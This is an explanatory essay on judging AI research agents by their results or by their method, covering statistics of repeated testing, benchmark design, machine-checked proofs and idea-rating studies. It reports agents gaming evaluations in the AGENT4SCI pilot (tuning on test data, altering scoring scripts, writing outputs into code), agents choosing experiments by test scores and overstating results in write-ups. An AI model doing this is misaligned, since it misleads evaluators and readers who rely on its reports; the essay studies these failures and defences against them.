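# Judging AI Research Agents by Their Discoveries or by Their Method

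## AI research agents and the two ways of judging them

An AI research agent is a system built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text that can write prose and computer code) that carries out several stages of research by itself, such as planning a study, running the experiments and writing the paper. Some writers call these systems "AI scientists". Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, rejects that name. Pennock grants that the tools can do research independently, but argues that they cannot count as authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for their contributions.

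*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 936 agents, run by 35 human laboratories, spent twelve weeks writing studies, reviewing one another's work and keeping a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. Times Higher Education reported that the agents' research was rigorous but less novel than human work (*Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*, 2026). Rigour and novelty are separate criteria because rigour concerns the agents' method and novelty concerns their results.

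An outcome score depends only on the result, such as a proof, a benchmark number, a novelty rating, or acceptance by reviewers. A method score depends on how the agent did the work and reported it, whatever it found.

### One project, from question to paper

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that does machine-learning research entirely on a computer. A user names a subfield. The system builds up a list of ideas, each with a title, a reason for pursuing it and an experimental plan, and searches a database of papers to drop ideas too close to published work. It then runs experiments in four steps: a preliminary investigation, the tuning of settings, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove one component at a time to find out what it contributed. Each step starts from the best-performing version from the step before.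 The system keeps notes on the experiments and uses them, along with the plots, to fill in a conference paper template section by section. Finally, an automated reviewer writes five reviews of the paper and merges them into a verdict with numerical scores.

A grader could attach a score of either kind at every stage.

| Stage | Example of an outcome score | Example of a method score |
|---|---|---|
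| Idea | How novel do raters find it? | Did the agent record its hypothesis and plan before running anything? |
| Experiment | How large is the gain on the benchmark? | How many versions did the agent try, and did it keep the test data out of the tuning? |
| Analysis | Does the answer match a known one? | Did the agent follow its plan, and does the effect return in a new run? |
| Paper | Do reviewers accept it? | Do the claims in the paper match the trace? |

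The trace is the full record of an agent's work: its steps, code, outputs and logs.

Checks on a research agent's work are much better at some stages of a project than at others. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, finds the strongest checks in the middle of a project, where a grader can run the code or measure performance on fresh data. At the idea stage, the agent is making a claim about something nobody yet knows, so raters can only judge how new the idea looks. At the review stage, one language model often grades another.

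### The same gain, reached in two ways

Suppose two agents each report a change to a training recipe that raises a model's accuracy by 2 points on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems with a common scoring rule). Agent A wrote down one change and one test in advance, and ran the test once. Agent B tried a hundred changes and reported the best. Both agents would get the same score if judged by outcome.

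If chance differences between runs shift the measured gain with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, about two thirds of worthless changes will land within 0.8 points of zero. If A's change does nothing, it will still show a gain of 2 points or more about 0.6% of the time. This probability of getting a result at least this large when there is no real effect is called the p-value. Researchers usually fix a significance threshold, often 5%, and call a result significant when its p-value falls below it. The threshold limits how often a single planned test of a worthless change will produce a false positive, which is a reported effect that does not exist.

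The threshold gives B no such protection. If all hundred of B's changes are worthless and the tries are independent, the best will show an average gain of about 2 points, and about 46% of such searches will produce a result at least as good as the one B reported. B's paper can still report a p-value of 0.6%, because the calculation for one test leaves out the other ninety-nine. Statisticians call it p-hacking when researchers try several analyses and report the one that gives the result they want.

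B may still have found a real improvement. To find out, the winning change has to be tested once more on held-out data, which the evaluator keeps from the agent and uses only to check its result. A real improvement will keep most of its gain, while the gain from a worthless change will fall towards zero. B should therefore lose method points for hiding the search or skipping the second test, but need not lose any for searching.

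The opposite mistake is to miss an effect that exists. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real effect of a given size. In A's set-up, with a 5% threshold, a true gain of 2 points would be significant about 80% of the time, and a true gain of 1 point only about 35% of the time. If A had found nothing, it could easily have missed a small improvement. King (2026) likewise says in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that a null result is meaningful only when the experiment was sensitive enough to find the predicted effect.

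Existing systems have behaved like B. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both choose which experiments to report using an internal reward that has access to test-set results, and both favoured experiments with strong test scores even when the training or validation results were weak. King wants evaluators to weigh the complete search, because a machine that can examine millions of variables will inevitably find patterns that look significant.

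Human scientists have practices for distinguishing cases like A's and B's. Preregistration means recording the hypothesis and the analysis plan before seeing the results. With a registered report, a journal also accepts the paper based on its plan. Reproduction means rerunning or rebuilding an analysis on the same data, while replication means testing the finding again with new data or a new run of the experiment. A grader can write such practices into a rubric (a list of specific criteria) and have an LLM judge (a language model that grades another system's work) apply it.

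The literature on agents also describes a narrower kind of process grading. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) writes outcome scoring as $M(a, c^*)$ and process scoring as $M(\tau, a, c^*)$, where $a$ is the agent's answer, $\tau$ is the sequence of the agent's actions and the outputs they returned, and $c^*$ is the answer key, which both formulas include. An evaluator can see that A planned its test and B did not disclose its search without an answer key, which makes method scores attractive for research whose answer is still unknown.

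### Three uses of a score

People use scores to compare systems, to decide whether to believe a particular result, and to train systems. A score can be good enough for comparing systems but poor for the other two uses. The automated reviewer in Lu and colleagues' system is an example. On conference papers from 2025, which its language model could not have seen in training, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers) was 66%. Human reviewers reached the same figure in an earlier consistency experiment at another conference. Lu and colleagues used the reviewer to compare versions of their system built on different language models, and found that newer models led to better-rated papers. In such a comparison, many of the reviewer's errors average out, provided they do not favour one version over another.

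A reader with a single paper is worse off. The reviewer accepted about half of the papers that the conference had rejected. Based on the published error rates, its "accept" raised the chance that the conference had accepted a paper from 44% to roughly 56%. That is a small increase, and the conference's decision doesn't prove that a paper is right.

Training demands the most of a score because it uses the score as a reward, a number that training adjusts the model to raise. Under Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. A score tracks quality in the cases where someone validated it, but training favours anything that raises the score, including features that merely used to accompany good work and are often easier to produce than the work itself. Ding and colleagues expect any agent to exploit a reward that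 it can satisfy without doing the underlying task. Leaderboards create a milder form of the same pressure when developers keep whichever version ranks highest.

Method scores can be gamed too. An agent could run a private trial, see the result, and then file it as a prediction. Method scores also have a weakness for comparing systems, because an agent that tests dull hypotheses impeccably and never finds anything would get full marks.

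### The case for outcomes and the case for method

Those who put outcomes first argue that rules of method, such as preregistration, exist because they tend to lead to true and useful findings. If an agent reaches such findings by an untidy route, it is hard to say what it has done wrong. King holds that AI scientists must be judged by what they discover prospectively, on problems still unsolved when the system starts, and that the final test of a claim is nature or formal proof. He considers review by another language model insufficient.

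The position is strongest in mathematics. Once a proof assistant (a program that verifies each logical step) accepts a proof, the number of earlier failed attempts doesn't matter, whereas Agent B's hundred tries weaken its statistical evidence. Ding and colleagues, whose survey is mostly about missing checks, count theorem provers among the clearest successes for this reason, along with FunSearch, in which a language model proposes programs and an evaluator runs them.

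Duede and Friedman also offer philosophical support in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, where they argue that a discoverer need not have special cognitive capacities, such as competence or awareness of its own reasoning. If they are right, an AI system can make a discovery without thinking like a scientist. How others should come to believe the discovery is a separate question.

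Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, imagine an oracle that correctly predicts every experiment in particle physics and every chemical reaction. They say that scientists would still not be satisfied, because they also want to understand. This is an argument against judging agents by correct predictions alone. It gives less support to judging them by rules of method, because an agent can also deliver explanations, and King proposes to test these by whether people who receive them can then solve problems they could not solve before.

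Those who put method first reply that most findings, unlike proofs, cannot be checked directly without another study. Examples are claims that a drug lowers blood pressure or that a training trick works across many models. Until someone runs that study, readers can judge such a claim only by how the researcher arrived at it. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) defend a strong form of this position in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, arguing that the process behind a result determines whether anyone is justified in believing it, and that outcome scores cannot detect a bad process. Across more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains, they found that in 68% of traces the agent gathered evidence and then went on without using it.

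The models in that experiment (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b) are well behind today's best, so the percentage is probably out of date. The breakdown by task gives some support to those who judge agents by their discoveries. Agents ignored evidence most often, in 82% of traces, on workflow tasks such as molecular simulation, where the best of them came close to full marks on the more guided versions. They ignored it less often, in 60% of traces, on tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, yet they did worse on those tasks. Ignoring evidence may do little harm when the steps are already laid out, but a great deal when the agent has to choose between explanations. A method score that penalised it equally on every task would be a poor guide to which agents get the right answer.

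Much of the dispute therefore depends on how often an independent check exists and what resources it requires. Ding and colleagues rank the kinds of check, with formal proof at the top and a language model's opinion at the bottom, and place much of the work on autonomous research in the lower half.

### What current benchmarks measure

The same survey is the most detailed account of how developers evaluate research agents in computing. It screened 125 works, kept 35, and reviewed the full papers on 24 runnable systems to record what each one discloses. Of these 24, 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or traces that a reviewer would need to reproduce a run. About 67% disclose how they selected the results they report. A second coder, working from the abstracts for ten systems, agreed with the first 90% of the time on released materials but only 60% of the time on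 selection, so the gap between code and traces is better supported than the figure for selection.

In their survey, Ding and colleagues judge that benchmarks for task completion are mature, while those for reproducibility or soundness are much newer. MLE-Bench, for example, gives agents 75 past contests from the data-science site Kaggle and awards medals by leaderboard rank. An agent that leaks the test labels into its training, or gets a high score by luck, receives the same medal as one that reasoned well. Ding and colleagues write that a leaderboard win "certifies output but not method". Benchmarks for research ideas rely on human raters, LLM judges or measures of overlap with earlier papers.

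A smaller group of benchmarks comes closer to judging an agent's method. PaperBench grades attempts to replicate published machine-learning papers against rubrics that the papers' authors validated, and CORE-Bench has agents reproduce results from released code and data. Ding and colleagues regard these as the strongest signal the field has, since the target is a published claim rather than a number the agent chose. But both measure skill at reproducing other people's work, so an agent could do well on them and still report the best of a hundred tries as its own discovery.

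King wants evaluators to replace the single score with separate reports on correctness, novelty, reproducibility, calibration (whether an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right), human intervention, cost, safety and several other qualities. A single total would hide trade-offs, since a system can be highly autonomous but scientifically weak. Separate scores help buyers compare systems and help readers decide how far to trust a result. They are harder to train on, because training usually needs one reward. Someone then has to choose weights or set a gate, which is a condition the agent must meet before any other score counts. A large enough benchmark gain can make up for ninety-nine unreported runs if the scores are weighted, but not if a gate requires the agent to report every run.

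## Scoring results that can be checked: proofs, predictions and benchmark gains

Outcome scores are most reliable when someone other than the author can check a result directly, because the check does not depend on the author's honesty or skill. In 2026, AI systems produced several mathematical results that can be checked this way. The simplest is a counterexample that a patient reader can partly verify by hand.

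### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which take several complex numbers and return the same number of complex numbers, each given by a polynomial. The Jacobian determinant of a map describes how it stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map is invertible near every point, meaning nearby inputs never share an output. According to the conjecture, the map must then be invertible as a whole, so no two inputs share an output, however far apart.

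In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a map in three dimensions that violates the conjecture, and credited the AI system Claude Fable with work leading to it. Terence Tao, a mathematician, wrote the map out on his blog What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Its three outputs are

$$
\begin{aligned}
F_1 &= (1+z_1z_2)^3z_3 + z_2^2(1+z_1z_2)(4+3z_1z_2)\\
F_2 &= z_2 + 3z_1(1+z_1z_2)^2z_3 + 3z_1z_2^2(4+3z_1z_2)\\
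F_3 &= 2z_1 - 3z_1^2z_2 - z_1^3z_3
\end{aligned}
$$

A brief calculation shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere. Yet the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, for example, $1+z_1z_2$ and $4+3z_1z_2$ both equal −1/2, so the first output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two outputs are zero.

This check doesn't depend on how Fable found the map. Tao thinks brute force is unlikely to have produced it. For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 coefficients have to vanish, but three general polynomials of degree seven in three variables have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. Something better than blind search presumably guided the system, but nobody needs to know what it was to accept the result. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) independently confirmed the map with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification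 of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

Understanding the map took longer than checking it. In his post, Tao explains the map in terms of multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The product is a cubic, and a typical cubic has three linear factors. Any of the three can be the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product, which is why three points share an output. Tao admits that he still lacks a fully satisfactory geometric explanation for one step. A score for whether the result is true would have been complete before any of this explanation existed.

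### The matrix multiplication exponent

Most theorems take longer to check. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is exactly 9/4. The exponent is the smallest power for which some method multiplies two n-by-n matrices in about $n^ω$ arithmetic operations. The schoolbook method gives 3. Volker Strassen reached about 2.81 in 1969, and later work brought the figure down to about 2.371 by 2024. Many researchers had expected the true value to be 2.

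Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains the two halves of the result. In October OpenAI published the faster method, which shows that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is at most 9/4. Human researchers then re-proved this bound. Rafael Pass gave an independent construction, and Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam showed that the bound holds for every field (number system with division). Shpilka (2026) wrote up the method for other specialists in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. The November paper, which is 111 pages long, proves by contradiction that no method does better. A faster algorithm could be used to shrink certain networks, which test whether the words in a list are all different, below the minimum size set by another theorem.

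A reader who cannot follow 111 pages can turn to the version in Lean, a proof assistant built around a small checking program called the kernel. OpenAI packaged the Lean version for a tool called Comparator. According to the tool's documentation in the Lean package registry, a user supplies a file that states the theorem, with no proof required, a second file that contains the proof, and a list of permitted axioms. Comparator tests whether the second file proves exactly the statement in the first using only those axioms. The statement file for the exponent is short. According to Maier, it defines programs that add, subtract and multiply, counts each operation as one unit, and states the theorem that the exponent equals 9/4 over every field.

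When Maier wrote at the end of November, nobody had reported an independent run of the check. On December 5, *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reported one. Go Check Yourself, a small auditing site, had rebuilt the proof's 592 modules and run them through two separate checkers. A second checker is useful because Lean's own kernel turned out in 2026 to have a bug that affected its soundness.

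The theorem came from heavy selection. According to *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, OpenAI put about 4,000 research questions to its model and published 730 manuscripts, with formal proofs for about 42% of the main results. This selection doesn't weaken the formalized results, because a sound kernel would pass no false theorems even if the model attempted 4,000 of them. By comparison, if a laboratory tested 4,000 worthless hypotheses at a 5% significance threshold, about 200 would pass by luck.

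An agent's method matters when its proofs haven't been formalized, because a plausible error can survive in the manuscript. OpenAI withdrew three unformalized papers in algebraic geometry after somebody found a sign error. The number of attempts also matters when comparing systems, because a model that proves 300 theorems from 400 questions is more reliable than one that needs 4,000 to prove the same number.

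### What a proof check leaves out

Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to decide whether that statement means what the author announced. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement as written compiles but is false and cannot be proved.

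An expert can easily spot that slip, but others are buried in definitions. A system from the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose formal statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions. The blogger had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of them carefully, and thought the best evidence that they are right is that the system proved the theorem. This inference is reasonable, because a garbled version of a true theorem will often be false and therefore unprovable, but it is weaker evidence than checking the definitions directly.

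Sometimes the theorem in the code is smaller than the one in the paper. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary of the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a grader who awarded a point for every paper with compiling code would have given about 13% of those points for the wrong theorem.

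The statement was also the hard part of OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object. A committee of five outside experts reviewed the proof. In early November Douglas and colleagues were comparing the definitions in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and three weeks later they had checked OpenAI's first submission. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) describes the outcome and marks the company's remaining material as unassessed. OpenAI's first formal theorem was a bit too weak to show that the constructed object was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

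The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. No proof checker could have caught this, because a theorem's truth doesn't depend on who had the idea. A similar dispute followed OpenAI's proof that a smooth fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity in finite time. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* noted that anyone can run the Lean version, so nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge had been using OpenAI's Codex for their own project, and Buckmaster wanted to know whether the company had trained its model on their drafts. Smithsonian Magazine reported that he did not accuse anyone, and that OpenAI denies its researchers or agents had seen the pair's work beforehand. To settle such a question, an outsider would need evidence about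 method, namely the training data and the trace.

Checked proofs can also become harder to interpret as people build on them. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) describes connecting two large Lean libraries to formalize a famous result that links number theory with the largest sporadic simple group. Definitions change as libraries grow, and a library can still compile after its users have lost track of what its theorems mean. Guu calls the resulting backlog "semantic debt" and sees expensive expert review as the only way to clear it.

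These gaps are narrow compared with those in other fields. Reading a statement of a few pages takes an expert far less work than refereeing the whole proof, and once the expert has judged the statement, nobody needs to referee the steps the machine checked.

### Predictions, laboratory tests and benchmark numbers

Outside mathematics the checks are less complete. The table orders four kinds of result by how much the check settles.

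| Result | What a successful check establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement is the intended one, and who deserves credit |
| Prospective prediction | The agent named the outcome before anyone knew it | Whether it was lucky, and how many other predictions it made |
| Laboratory test | The effect appeared under the conditions of the test | Whether the effect appears elsewhere, for instance in patients |
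| Benchmark number | The system reached this score on this test set | Whether the gain holds on new data, and whether the agent had used the test set |

The order is rough, and a laboratory test of a prediction made in advance belongs in two rows. When an agent predicts a result in advance, the answer does not exist yet, so the agent cannot have copied it or tuned its work to fit it. The agent can still be right by luck. A system that guesses at ten yes-or-no outcomes has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. If a thousand systems each make ten guesses, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is about 62%. Evaluators therefore need to register the system as well as the prediction, or the winner's record will be weak evidence of skill.

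Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a case that comes close to a prospective prediction. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, had spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. Before publishing the answer, he described the problem to Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's hypothesis-generating agent. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations, and the first was his unpublished finding that the bacteria acquire tails from viruses and use them to enter new host species. This is good evidence that the agent can produce a correct idea it could not have read as a finished result. It is weaker evidence of how often the agent does so, because a company choosing which story to tell will naturally choose a success.

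The same account describes how Gary Peltz at Stanford looked for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He picked two candidates and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his had any benefit, while two of the agent's blocked fibrosis and promoted regeneration of liver cells. This is a useful finding about the two drugs, though results in cells may not hold in patients. It is weak evidence that the agent chooses better than the scientist, because if two of the five drugs work and both sides picked at random, both successes would fall among the agent's three picks 30% of the time.

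Benchmark scores come last because an agent can get them so easily. It can compute a score hundreds of times in a night and adjust its work after each one, whereas each laboratory test takes weeks and uses up cells.

### The hill-climbing loop

Most automated improvement of machine-learning systems uses a loop called hill climbing. The agent starts from a working model with a known score. It proposes a change, such as a different learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the model), edits the code, trains the new version and runs the scoring script. If the new score beats the best so far, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it returns to the previous version and tries another change. AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind agent, maintains a population of programs and produces each new generation from the highest scorers.

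Repeatedly trying changes and keeping those that raise the score is safe when the score is exact. If a program provably sorts every list and uses fewer operations than its predecessor, the gain is real, however many attempts failed before it. Most benchmark scores, however, are estimates. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly in the long run, its score on a random test of 1,600 questions will vary by about 1 point in either direction, and differences between training runs add further noise. The process therefore keeps changes that scored higher by luck as well as real improvements.

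The size of the effect is easy to work out. Suppose an agent tries 100 variants, none of which has any real gain, and each measured gain is pure noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. Write $e_i$ for the noise in the score of variant $i$. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, then

$$
\mathbb{E}\left[\max(e_1,\dots,e_{100})\right] \approx 2.5 \text{ points.}
$$

The agent will on average report a gain of 2.5 points even with no real improvement. The average false gain is 1.5 points with 10 variants, 3.2 with 1,000 and 3.9 with 10,000, so most of it comes from the early variants. The effect is smaller when variants resemble each other, because they make many of the same mistakes. As with Agent B's search, the winner's expected gain on a fresh test set is zero.

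Real searches usually include some good ideas, so part of the winner's measured gain is real. Suppose the true gains of the 100 variants also vary, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 points. On average, the best measured gain will be about 2.8 points, five times that variant's true gain of about 0.56.

An agent aiming for real improvement should therefore use some of its budget to repeat measurements. If it scores each of the 100 variants four times, on separate test data, the noise halves and the winner's true gain rises to about 0.9 points. If it instead scores 400 variants once each, the winner's true gain is only about 0.66 points, although its reported gain will be much larger. An outcome score computed on the search data rewards the worse strategy.

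### Protecting the test set

A fresh test set corrects the exaggeration only once. If the agent sees the new score and keeps adjusting its model, later scores on that set can be exaggerated too.

An extreme example shows how much scores alone can reveal about a test's answers. Suppose someone submits 1,000 sheets of random answers to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, without reading any of them. Each sheet will score about 50%, give or take half a percentage point. They then reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below 50% and take a majority vote of all the sheets on each question. The combined sheet will score about 60% on this test, but 50% on new questions.

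Two methods from 2015 limit the leak by restricting what the scorer reveals. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed one of them, the Ladder algorithm, for competition leaderboards. The scorer compares each submission with the best so far. If the new one is better by more than a fixed step, the scorer announces its score, rounded to that step. Otherwise it repeats the old best score. In the example of the random sheets, nearly every reply would be the same, so the attacker could not tell which sheets to reverse. Blum and Hardt proved that the possible error in the leading score grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of submissions, so a thousand times as many submissions would make that score only slightly less trustworthy.

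The reusable holdout, by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, works for more general questions about data. The scorer computes each answer twice, on the training data and on the held-out data. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training answer, which the analyst already had. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out answer with a little random noise added and deducts one from a budget. So the analyst learns about the held-out data mainly when an apparent finding does not hold there. When the budget runs out, the scorer needs new held-out data.

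Both methods hide real improvements smaller than the step or threshold. They also assume that the agent can reach the test data only through the scorer, but a coding agent with access to the files can open them directly.

### AGENT4SCI

In a pilot for *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the published paper, original code and data for each of 12 scientific benchmark tasks and asked it to improve the reported score. On 5 of the 12, the agent gamed the evaluation by reporting results on a favourable part of the test set, using test data to choose settings, altering the scoring script or writing the final outputs directly into the code. Zhong and colleagues do not assume malicious intent. Scientific code often lacks a clear metric or a fixed division of the data, which leaves an agent plenty of room to game the evaluation.

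Their testbed, AGENT4SCI, closes these openings with a good deal of human work. It covers 25 tasks from 20 benchmarks in 11 scientific domains, including predicting carbon in forests and cleaning up signals in the search for dark matter. For each benchmark, the team first reproduced the published result and set a fixed data split. The agent under test receives only the training and validation data, and submits its code, logs and trained model. A separate agent runs the submission on the hidden test set and computes the score, and a third reads the trace for signs of cheating. The protocol is stricter than the Ladder because the agent under test gets no feedback from the test set.

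Four agents each had 12 hours and eight high-end processors per run. Claude Opus 4.6 improved on the published best by 10.4% on average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 9.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 6.8% and Codex, running GPT-5.4, by 4.4%. At least one agent beat the published best on every benchmark. The auditors flagged no run for misconduct. The team has ties to Anthropic, and an Anthropic model did the default auditing, so it helps that auditors from three model families re-examined half the runs and agreed. The same auditors had caught every known case of cheating in the pilot. The final protocol changed several things at once, so the results don't show which safeguard did most to stop the gaming.

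Two benchmarks, on power grids and on images of Mars, contribute more than half of Opus's total gain and skew its average. Its median gain is 5.6%. The claim that every benchmark improved relies on counting only the best of four agents on each test set, which is a small version of the best-of-many problem. This hardly matters for a gain of 64%, but it could matter for the few winning gains below 2%, especially since Zhong and colleagues warn that long runs vary.

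The agents got their gains by tuning learning rates, enlarging models, swapping in newer components and augmenting the data. They rarely used ideas specific to the scientific problem, and Opus repeatedly treated a standard learning-rate schedule as a creative breakthrough. The carbon forecasts did improve on hidden data, so a forester who wants better forecasts has no reason to object. But the way the agents made these gains is a reason not to treat the score as a measure of scientific insight. Judging insight requires someone to look at what the agent did.

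Zhong and colleagues then added written instructions that pushed the agents to read the literature, keep the processors busy and check every hour whether they were merely tweaking settings. Opus's average gain rose to 20.1% and Codex's to 8.1%. On the power-grid task, Opus used the physics of the problem by training the model on violations of Kirchhoff's laws and then refining its output with the power-flow equations. Its gain on that task rose from 64% to 91%. In this case better working habits accompanied better results, although Codex, with similar instructions, did worse on the same task than the published baseline.

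### Matching a human discovery

Beating a published baseline is an easy test if nobody has tuned the baseline hard. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, InnovationEval, from the research group Epoch AI. It measures whether an agent can invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the agent's model had never seen. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The score is the share of the human method's gain that the agent's method achieves.

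GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite running experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent. The test also used only one target method, which is a small sample, and models have improved since. It still supports using outcome scores, because readers who saw only the agents' papers would have thought too highly of the work, and an independently computed number corrected that impression.

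ResearchGym, a benchmark by Aniketh Garikaparthi, Manasi Patwardhan and Arman Cohan, has a similar design. It gives an agent the data, baselines and scoring code from published machine-learning papers but withholds the method each paper introduced. An agent built on GPT-5, which is now an old model, beat the supplied baselines in only one of 15 runs. Such tests can only use discoveries that people have already made, and each test stops being valid once the paper is in new models' training data.

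### When ideas outnumber checks

New discoveries have to be checked from scratch. Google DeepMind argues that this checking is becoming the main constraint on science, because agents can now produce many conjectures easily, while testing them remains slow and expensive. Cell cultures need time to grow however fast the agent works. Even AlphaEvolve's best output in a field like materials science is a candidate that somebody still has to make and measure. DeepMind has an interest in this argument, since it builds such agents and is investing in automated laboratories, but the difference in speed between conjecturing and testing supports it.

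Suppose agents produce 10,000 hypotheses, of which 1% are true, and a laboratory can test 100. If it picks at random, it will confirm about one. Now suppose a cheap preliminary screen passes half of the true hypotheses and 5% of the false ones. About 545 will pass, 50 of them true, and the laboratory will confirm about nine. If the agents then produce 100,000 hypotheses of the same quality, the laboratory will still confirm about nine, because it can still test only 100. To confirm more, it would need more capacity, better hypotheses or a more accurate screen.

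Mathematics is a partial exception, since a computer can check proofs. Yet Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's work on the proof-writing agent Aletheia, expects "proof indigestion" there too, as AI systems produce results faster than people can review them. Guu's backlog of unread definitions is an early example of this.

An outcome score is still the best way to judge the hundred hypotheses that reach the laboratory, but the shortage of checks leaves the other 9,900 without one. Someone has to rank those using evidence that is easier to gather, such as how new an idea looks, what reviewers think of it, or how carefully the agent arrived at it.

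## Scoring novelty and acceptance by reviewers

When a research question has no answer key and a direct test is too slow or expensive, someone has to judge the work and score it. Evaluators have used experts who rate an idea before anyone tries it, language models that review the finished paper, conference reviewers who don't know who wrote the paper, and researchers who have already spent months on the same question. These reviewers see different parts of the work. An expert reading a proposal has no results to go on, and a conference reviewer usually sees results without checking the code behind them.

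### Ideas before and after the experiment

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared 49 research ideas from human experts with 49 from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the ideas were about prompting language models, and the agent worked on the same topics as the experts. A language model rewrote every proposal in one style so that the prose would not reveal its author. Then 79 researchers rated the proposals from 1 to 10. The agent's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the experts' 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The agent's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

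The experts probably did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49, 37 came up with their idea specifically for the study, and on average they ranked it at about the top 43% of their own past ideas.

The reviewers also often disagreed. When Si and colleagues split them into two halves, the halves agreed on which ideas belonged in the top or bottom quarter only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study could still detect a difference of 0.8 points between two sources of ideas because it averaged more than a hundred reviews for each source. A single idea had only two to four reviews, so its average was uncertain by roughly a point, which makes such ratings unreliable for picking the best idea.

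A reviewer who sees only one proposal also can't tell that the agent has produced the same idea many times. The agent generated 4,000 candidate ideas on each topic, of which only about 200 were distinct.

In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether the ratings still held after the ideas were carried out. They randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out one idea each, 19 from experts and 24 from the agent. The researchers spent 103 hours on average, could adjust the experiments but not the core method, and wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the projects without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives the mean scores out of 10.

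| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure. They finished below the human ideas, but when each project counts once, that gap could be due to chance. There is much stronger evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell further than the human ideas' scores, with p-values between 0.001 and 0.025. Even novelty fell by a full point, although the core methods had not changed, so the earlier novelty score must have depended partly on what reviewers expected.

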